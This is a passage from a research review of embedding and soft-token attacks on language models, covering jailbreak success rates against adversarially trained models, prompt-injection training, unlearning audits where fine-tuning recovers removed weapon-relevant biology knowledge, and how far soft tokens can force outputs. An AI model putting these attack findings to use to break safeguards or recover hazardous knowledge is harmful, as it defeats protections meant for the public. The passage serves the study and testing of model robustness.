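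Small perturbation balls are not the whole explanation, because a model trained without them still failed against one attack. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) retrained Llama-3-8B with CAT, limiting the number of perturbation steps but not the perturbation's size. GCG then succeeded on 4% of requests and PAIR on 13%, but Inpainting, an attack based on a diffusion language model, succeeded on 88%. Inpainting also succeeded on 94% of requests against a model with latent adversarial training and on 77% against a version of MixAT that trains on some GCG suffixes. The judge, StrongREJECT, used a lenient threshold of 0.5, which probably inflates these figures, but the same judge scored the low GCG rates.

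Hu and colleagues attribute the gap to the choice of training requests. Adversarial training searches for the worst perturbation near each request in a fixed set, so it doesn't protect against natural prompts far from all of those requests. When they trained on diffusion-written prompts without perturbations, Inpainting's success rate fell to 23%, but Best-of-N's was still 88%. With both kinds of training combined, the rates were 32% for Inpainting and 0% for Best-of-N. The new prompts came from the same kind of generator as the Inpainting attack, which gave this defense an advantage in that test.

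For prompt injection, training on vectors has so far brought no benefit over training on text. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, inserted ten trainable vectors into the injected text, in one of three placements, and optimized them for five or ten steps before each weight update of Llama-3.1-8B. Across the six set-ups, injections from the SEP benchmark succeeded 2.2% to 7.0% of the time, compared with 1.8% after training on fixed text attacks and 98.1% with no defense. Ten steps always gave better protection than five, but with the vectors between sentences, the score on a general knowledge test fell from 45.2% to 25.9%. SEP's injections do not adapt to the model, and models trained on fixed text have done well on such tests and then failed against adaptive attacks. The comparison therefore does not show which training would protect better against a determined attacker.

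None of these results contradicts the inclusion argument. The models had been trained to withstand short attacks, and a stronger embedding attack might have broken them as easily as the rewritten prompts did. A tester has to run strong embedding and token attacks on the same finished model to show that the measured bound fails.

### Fine-tuning as an empirical over-estimate

Che and colleagues ran token and embedding attacks on the same models, but their embedding attack was not the version that the argument covers. They used eight methods to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct unlearn biology that could help someone build a weapon. They took eight checkpoints from each method and added one model released by another group, for a total of 65 models. On each model they ran five kinds of prompt attack, including GCG, AutoPrompt and PAIR, and six "tampering" attacks, which change the model's weights or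 internal states. One of the six was an embedding attack. They counted an attack as successful if it raised the model's accuracy on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of the unlearned material.

The table gives accuracy in percent for the best checkpoint of each method.

| Unlearning method | No attack | Best of 5 prompt attacks | Best of 6 tampering attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70 | 75 | 71 |
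| Gradient difference | 25 | 27 | 67 |
| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | 32 | 39 | 64 |
| RepNoise | 29 | 30 | 65 |
| ELM | 24 | 38 | 71 |
| Representation rerouting (circuit breakers) | 26 | 28 | 66 |
| TAR | 28 | 29 | 36 |
| PB&J | 31 | 32 | 64 |

On all eight unlearned models, some tampering attack recovered more than any prompt attack did, mostly because of fine-tuning. The better of two fine-tuning attacks matched or beat the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. It also matched or beat an attack from the UK AI Security Institute, which was kept secret from most of the researchers, on 60 of the 65.

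No such result exists for the embedding attack. On the original model, the best prompt attack reached 75% and the best tampering attack 71%, so at least one prompt attack did better than the embedding attack. This is possible because the group's embedding attack was universal and capped, so its allowed set excluded most of the strings GCG could produce.

Fine-tuning tends to over-estimate what a prompt can do, but it isn't guaranteed to. A prompt isn't a special case of 16 steps of weight updates, so fine-tuning doesn't have to do at least as well, and on five models the secret attack did better. Fine-tuning could also overshoot by teaching the model new biology instead of recovering what it had unlearned. That can't explain all of the gain, because a single step on 64 harmless biology texts raised accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods.

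The embedding attack did better as a predictor. Across the 65 models, its success correlated positively with the success of the prompt attacks, and so did the success of latent-space attacks, pruning and fine-tuning on unrelated text. The evidence is weaker than the number of models suggests, because eight checkpoints from one training run resemble each other. Correlations with the secret attack were weaker, and only those for pruning and unrelated fine-tuning remained clear. The prompt attacks also correlated strongly with each other (0.78 to 0.97).

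The group also tested whether tampering attacks add information that prompt attacks lack. It predicted the result of the worst prompt attack on each model from small sets of other attacks, leaving out one unlearning method at a time. The most accurate set of three was BEAST, PAIR and the embedding attack. With four predictors, allowing tampering attacks raised the best correlation between predicted and true results from 0.77 to 0.83. Part of that gain is automatic, because the larger search still included every set of prompt attacks and so could not have produced a lower best correlation. Tampering attacks did not consistently help predict the average prompt attack result.

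The evidence on jailbreaks is thin because it covers only nine models, all versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Fine-tuning matched or beat the best prompt attack on every model except one that had been trained to comply with everything. The success of tampering attacks correlated with that of Cascade, a proprietary multi-turn attack, but not clearly with that of single-turn prompts. Tampering attacks generally did no better than Cascade.

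### Ranking models with a fast attack

An attack can predict how well other attacks will work without succeeding as often as they do. If an attack succeeded exactly half as often as the best token attack on every model, its success rate would be useless as an upper bound, but it would still rank the models in the same order.

In *Fast Proxies*, Beyer and colleagues looked for such a stand-in using 33 open models and 300 harmful requests. They combined six attacks: GCG, BEAST, PAIR, AutoDAN, a collection of human-written jailbreaks, and AmpleGCG, a model that generates suffixes. Together these attacks tried 727 prompts per request, and a request counted as broken if two judges both flagged the answer to any of those prompts. They compared these slow attacks with three fast tests: an embedding attack, writing the opening of a compliant answer into the model's reply (prefilling), and simply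 sending the request. The last two took about a second per request, less than the embedding attack.

Plain requests gave the best ranking across model families, with a rank correlation of 0.94 with the six attacks, compared with 0.79 and 0.90 for the other two tests. They also ranked variants of Llama-3-8B at least as well as the other tests did, and did clearly better on models with different amounts of circuit-breaker training. Plain requests usually worked less than 5% of the time, except on models that the six attacks broke almost completely, but even a small success rate can help rank a model if the tester uses enough requests to measure it.

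With fewer than 50 requests, the embedding attack ranked models better than plain requests did, because plain requests often produced no successes. It also gave better estimates of the six attacks' success rate, with a linear correlation of up to 0.87, though even that leaves about a quarter of the variation between models unexplained. The study mostly covered models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, so the relationship may be different for larger ones.

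*Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* had earlier suggested a much closer link, reporting a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under continuous attack and its loss under GCG. However, the reported p-value of 0.0075 corresponds to only four data points. All four were versions of Gemma trained with the same method, so the correlation is weak evidence about models trained in other ways.

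A proxy can also fail when a new kind of attack appears. Hu and colleagues found that continuous adversarial training of Llama-3-8B reduced the success rate of plain requests on the test set from 33% to 0%, and that of GCG from 39% to 4%. By either measure, the training made the model much safer. But it reduced the success rate of inpainting, which was not among the six attacks in *Fast Proxies*, only from 98% to 88%.

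## Whether embedding attacks are too strong to be informative

Well-tuned embedding attacks have broken almost every chat model that researchers have tried them on. The resulting 100% success rate is a valid upper bound for text attacks, but it is useless because no success rate can exceed 100% and a carefully trained model would score the same as a carelessly trained one. Another concern is answer forcing, in which the model may output a string that came from the optimized vectors and not from its weights.

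Both problems make a success weaker evidence. Let p be the chance, before the test, that a model has some weakness, such as knowledge it should have unlearned. Let w be the attack's success rate on models with the weakness and q its success rate on models without it. After a success, the chance that the model has the weakness is

pw / ( pw + (1 − p)q ).

If p is 50%, w is 95% and q is 5%, a success raises the chance to 95%. If the attack always succeeds on both kinds of model, the developer learns nothing from a success, and the chance stays at 50%.

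### An audit that could not tell models apart

Unlearning lets a tester measure q directly, because the test can include a model that never knew the facts. *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2025, a different group from the one behind *SecPO*) did this with TOFU, a benchmark of invented facts. It compared untouched models, models trained on those facts, and models that had then unlearned them by one of seven methods. If unlearning works, the attack should need more soft tokens after unlearning than before.

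For each question, the attack appended soft tokens and optimized them for up to 3,000 steps to make the model output the correct answer. If that failed, it doubled the number of tokens and tried again. The table gives the average number of soft tokens needed.

| Version of the model | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 3.07 | 3.11 |
| Trained on the facts | 2.95 | 3.21 |
| Trained, then unlearned (seven methods) | 3.06–3.40 | 3.11–3.33 |

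No pair of models differed significantly in how easily the attack extracted the answers. With 10,000 steps, one or two soft tokens were enough for every answer. The untouched Llama-2 can't have known the facts because it predates the benchmark, yet the attack extracted them from it just as easily.

The study could have missed small differences. The standard deviations were about as large as the averages, and the lowest p-value, 0.509, suggests about 50 observations per model. A test of that size would usually miss a difference of one soft token. Still, a small difference in effort would not make the success rate itself informative, since the attack worked on models with nothing to extract.

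A second test used the version of Llama-2 that had unlearned the Harry Potter books. That model needed between 4.1 and 6.5 soft tokens on average, depending on the prompt format, while an ordinary Llama-3 needed 5.6. This comparison is weaker because the two models have different architectures. Chen and colleagues also trained a classifier to tell vectors optimized for the untouched model from those optimized for the trained one, but it did not generalize to the unlearned models.

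Chen and colleagues used the answer itself as the optimization target, whereas Schwinn and colleagues had used openings that did not reveal it. The audit shows that a success means little when the attacker supplies the answer, but it does not show this for attacks that supply only the opening.

To show how far answer forcing can go, Chen and colleagues also made models output random strings, with no request in the prompt. One soft token was enough to produce 150 characters, and ten were enough to produce more than 400. The attack had to work for five different strings at each length, although some runs needed up to ten restarts. The paper's list of contributions describes these strings as 150 and 400 random *tokens*, but they were made of single characters drawn from a set of 94 letters, digits and symbols.

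### How much information a soft token can carry

A character drawn at random from a set of 94 carries log₂ 94, or about 6.55, bits, so a string of 150 such characters carries about 983 bits. A token from a vocabulary of 32,000 carries at most 15 bits, so specifying an arbitrary string of this kind would take at least 66 hard tokens.

This limit holds no matter how good the search is. Under greedy decoding, each suffix leads to one output, so all the 20-token suffixes together can produce at most 2^299 different outputs. Since there are 2^983 possible strings, the chance that at least one 20-token suffix produces a randomly drawn string is at most 2^−684.

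One soft token of 4,096 numbers, stored with 16 bits each, has a raw capacity of 65,536 bits, about 67 times what the string needs. A model can use only part of that. Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, measured how much by optimizing a single input vector until a frozen model could reproduce a given text with at least 99% of its tokens correct. Llama-3.1-8B reproduced up to 1,568 tokens from novels and up to 792 tokens of random words. They measured the information that the vector added as

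H(text without the vector) − H(text with the vector),

where H is the number of bits of uncertainty that the model has about the text. For random words the difference was about 4,500 bits, or 7% of the raw capacity. The 150-character string needs about a fifth of that, so computing time probably limited Chen and colleagues more than the size of the vector did.

Kuratov and colleagues found almost the same capacity for old novels, which the models may have seen in training, as for fan fiction published after the models. Models also don't have to generate the text token by token. *Exploring the Latent Capacity of LLMs for One-Step Text Generation* (Mezentsev and Oseledets, 2025) reports hundreds of correct tokens from two learned vectors in a single forward pass.

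Token attacks can force answers too, because real answers often need far fewer bits than random strings. Picking one name out of a million takes 20 bits, and a 20-token suffix can carry 299. *BLADE* (2026) tests unlearned versions of Llama-3.2-1B with GCG, using the correct answer as the target, so a success could also come from information in the suffix. GCG's weaker search makes it harder to force an answer this way. Chen and colleagues suggest that hard-token attacks might suit audits better for that reason, but they did not test the idea.

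### Fort's scaling law

Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, measured how the length of the text an attacker can force depends on how much of the input the attacker controls. The attack changed the vectors right after the embedding layer, which makes it an embedding attack under another name. Its targets were random tokens. The longest target it could force half the time was roughly

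t_max = κ · f · a / n.

Here a is the number of input positions the attacker controls, and f is the fraction of each vector's entries that the attacker may change. The same changes must work for n prompts at once, each with its own target. The constant κ depends on the model. For Pythia-1.4B it was about 128, so an attacker who controlled one vector could dictate 128 tokens after one prompt, or 16 tokens after each of eight prompts.

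The number of bits the attacker has to control for each bit of output is

χ = d · b / (κ · log₂ |V|),

with d for the length of a vector, b for the bits per number and |V| for the size of the vocabulary. For Pythia-1.4B this is 2,048 × 16 / (128.4 × 15.6), or about 16. The five Pythia models had values between 15 and 25. Phi-1, from another family, had 49, so the ratio is only roughly constant.

On the smallest Pythia model, Fort also tried replacing input tokens, testing the whole vocabulary at one position after another. This attack took about eight input tokens to determine one output token. That is 8.3 bits of input per bit of output, compared with 21.7 for the vectors, so the token attack used its bits more efficiently. Vectors are powerful because each one in this model has 8,192 raw bits, whereas a token has fewer than 16.

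Putting up to 100 random tokens between the attack and the forced text made no visible difference. With 2,000 tokens in between, one vector still controlled about eight tokens of output.

### Soft tokens against reasoning models

In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI used soft tokens to test whether models resist attacks better when they reason for longer. They attacked o1-preview and o1-mini, two reasoning models from 2024. Each prompt contained a math problem and a marked passage that the model was told to ignore. The attacker controlled the passage and wanted the model to answer with either 42, the correct answer plus one, or seven times the correct answer.

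Because the model writes a long reasoning text before its answer, the group sampled reasoning texts of various lengths for a set of training problems, then optimized the soft tokens to make each text, followed by the attacker's answer, as likely as possible. They measured success on other problems. If the attacker wants the answer 42, the soft tokens can contain it. For the other two goals, the model still has to solve a problem that wasn't used in the optimization, so the attack has to change what the model does rather than supply the result.

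Without constraints, adding soft tokens quickly brought the attack's success rate close to one, and the vectors grew to more than 1,000 times the length of ordinary embeddings. The group therefore ran a second version that shrank the vectors to the average length of a real embedding every few steps. Against this version, longer reasoning helped the models on nearly all tasks, although attacks with enough soft tokens still worked quite well. The models did worst when the problem was hard and the attacker's goal was easy.

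Zaremba and colleagues call soft tokens an unrealistic attack but suggest that the results might serve as an upper bound on an attacker's success. Without constraints on the embeddings, that bound is almost uninformative. When the embeddings' norm is capped, the results differ between short and long reasoning, but they are not a proven upper bound. Zaremba and colleagues were less confident that they had found the strongest capped attack, and the cap excludes every real token whose embedding has an above-average norm.

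### Universal attacks on unseen requests

One way to prevent answer forcing is to optimize a single set of soft tokens on some requests and score it on others, as OpenAI did. Scoring it on the training requests is not enough, because the soft tokens could encode the answers to all of them. For example, a universal attack that has to produce five-token answers to 55 questions must force 275 tokens in total. If κ is 128, Fort's law implies that one soft token is too few but three are enough.

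In their Harry Potter experiment, Schwinn and colleagues also tested attacks on questions that weren't used for optimization. Their best universal attack, optimized on a quarter of the questions, recovered 28.6% of the answers to the rest, compared with 30.9% when they optimized and scored an attack on the same questions. Answers encoded in the attack during optimization therefore can't explain much of its success. Some answers could still leak if the same names answer questions in both sets, so a tester should remove such overlaps.

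As with GCG, the failure of a universal embedding attack is weaker evidence of robustness than the failure of an attack optimized for a single request. Universal attacks also don't avoid saturation, since they produced at least one answer without a refusal phrase on nearly every new request to Llama-2-7B-Chat.

### Caps on the vectors

Like embedding attacks, PGD on images gives the attacker more control than is needed to choose the model's output. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 pixel values, while naming one of ten classes takes 3.3 bits. PGD is still informative because a small bound ε on the perturbation keeps the picture recognizable, so the correct label stays the same. Some embedding attacks, such as those in *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*, have a comparable limit.

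A limit on the size of embedding perturbations can exclude all other text. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) changes each number in an embedding of BERT-tiny, a very small language model, by at most 0.001 or 0.002. Turning a token into its nearest neighbor requires changing some number by at least 0.030, and by 0.106 for the median token. Changes too small to reach another token can still have a large effect. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) uses them to make answers safer, and on four of five models they eliminated every response that a safety filter had flagged. Each altered vector remained closest to its original token. A test limited to such small changes therefore measures sensitivity to inputs that no text can produce.

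Capping the length of appended soft tokens avoids this problem if the cap is at least the length of the longest real embedding. However, a length cap may not stop answer forcing. There are 2^4096 vectors of 4,096 numbers in which every entry is either +c or −c. They all have the same length, and there are enough of them to specify four of the 150-character strings. A model may not respond precisely enough to tell them all apart, but the cap doesn't rule it out.

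Restricting which entries the attacker can change limits the information more directly. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* let the attacker change 112 of the 3,584 entries in each embedding. If Fort's ratios for the Pythia models also apply to Gemma, the attacker could still control roughly five to eight output tokens per altered embedding. But replacing a token normally changes all the entries, so the restricted attack no longer includes token attacks.

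### Controls that lack the knowledge

A tester can also run the same attack on a model that never learned the information and compare the success rates. In the TOFU audit, this comparison immediately revealed the problem. If the attack succeeds on the unlearned model but fails on the one that never learned the information, the information probably came from the unlearned model's weights.

The control should get the same number of tries as the attacked model. Schwinn and colleagues combined their attack with repeated sampling and recovered correct answers to 38.2% of the Harry Potter questions, more than the 34.5% the original model got right with one answer per question. Some of those answers may have been lucky guesses. Testing a model that had never learned about the books would have shown how many, but the study did not include one.

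A suitable control is hard to find for real knowledge. Retraining a large model without certain data takes enormous computation, and a smaller model may fail for other reasons. Leaving out the data may not remove the knowledge either, because models often infer information that was missing from their training data (*Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning*, 2026). If the control and the unlearned model can both work out a dangerous procedure, they will score the same even though the unlearned model is still dangerous.

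Keeping the answer out of the attack is sometimes simpler. Toketive, the attack in *The Tokens Remember* (2026), splits the same question into unusual tokens and uses only the released model, with no reference answers. Across several models and methods of editing or unlearning, the original response was among its top five guesses 74.5% of the time. This attack is much weaker than free soft tokens, but its successes are easier to interpret because the answers weren't used to build it.

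### Curves instead of a single rate

Two models that both eventually fail may differ in how quickly they fail. Suppose an attack breaks both on every request after 1,000 steps, but after 20 steps it has broken one on 80% of requests and the other on 10%. Plotting the success rate against the number of steps would show this difference even though the final rates are equal. Zaremba and colleagues plotted success in this way against the number of steps, the number of soft tokens and the amount of reasoning.

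Such curves don't always separate models. The TOFU audit also measured effort, as the number of soft tokens needed within 3,000 steps, and found no difference. In *Accidental Vulnerability*, Pandey, Simko and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on six datasets and ran an embedding attack after every 50 training steps. The attack's success rate rose and fell with few consistent trends. GCG, which they ran on the finished models, separated them much better. Its success rate was 13.8% on the original model, 15.0% to 18.8% after training on harmless data, and 35.0% and 56.3% after training on the two harmful datasets.

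Pandey and colleagues used the embedding attack from the circuit-breaker paper, which Schwinn and Geisler had shown to be weak, so excessive strength is probably not the reason here. The attack's weakness also shows a drawback of measuring effort, since the curve depends on the optimizer as well as the model. To compare models, a tester has to fix the attack settings and repeat the runs from several starting points. The number of steps also has no obvious meaning for someone who can only send text, because a model that takes ten times as many steps to break with an embedding attack isn't necessarily ten times as hard to break with text.

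### Open-weight models

For a model with public weights, the attack is realistic, and a success rate near 100% is a finding about the model's actual security.

Some larger systems also accept vectors from outside. Besides models that read images, Fort names retrieval systems that insert encoded documents directly into the model. *LatentLens* (2026) studies multi-agent systems in which a model's internal state is linearly transformed into an input vector without being converted to text. An attacker who controlled one agent might be able to send harmful vectors to another, but would still need the receiving model's weights or a good substitute to optimize them.

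Anyone with the weights can also fine-tune the model. In the unlearning experiments of Che and colleagues, fine-tuning usually recovered more of the unlearned knowledge than an embedding attack did. A developer who releases weights therefore has to test both.

Answer forcing is much more a problem for testing than a practical threat, because an attacker who can write the whole answer into the target already knows it. But Chen and colleagues warn that part of the answer may be enough to get the rest. A tester can check this by putting only the first part of an answer in the target, scoring what follows, and comparing the score with a control model's to see how much could have been guessed.

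Che and colleagues defend tests that are harsher than expected use by comparing them to building design, where engineers plan for several times the expected load. The comparison works only if some designs can pass. In their experiments, the unlearning method TAR came closest to passing, but the resulting model often had trouble writing fluently and scored 0.12 on a test of long answers, compared with 0.78 for the original model.
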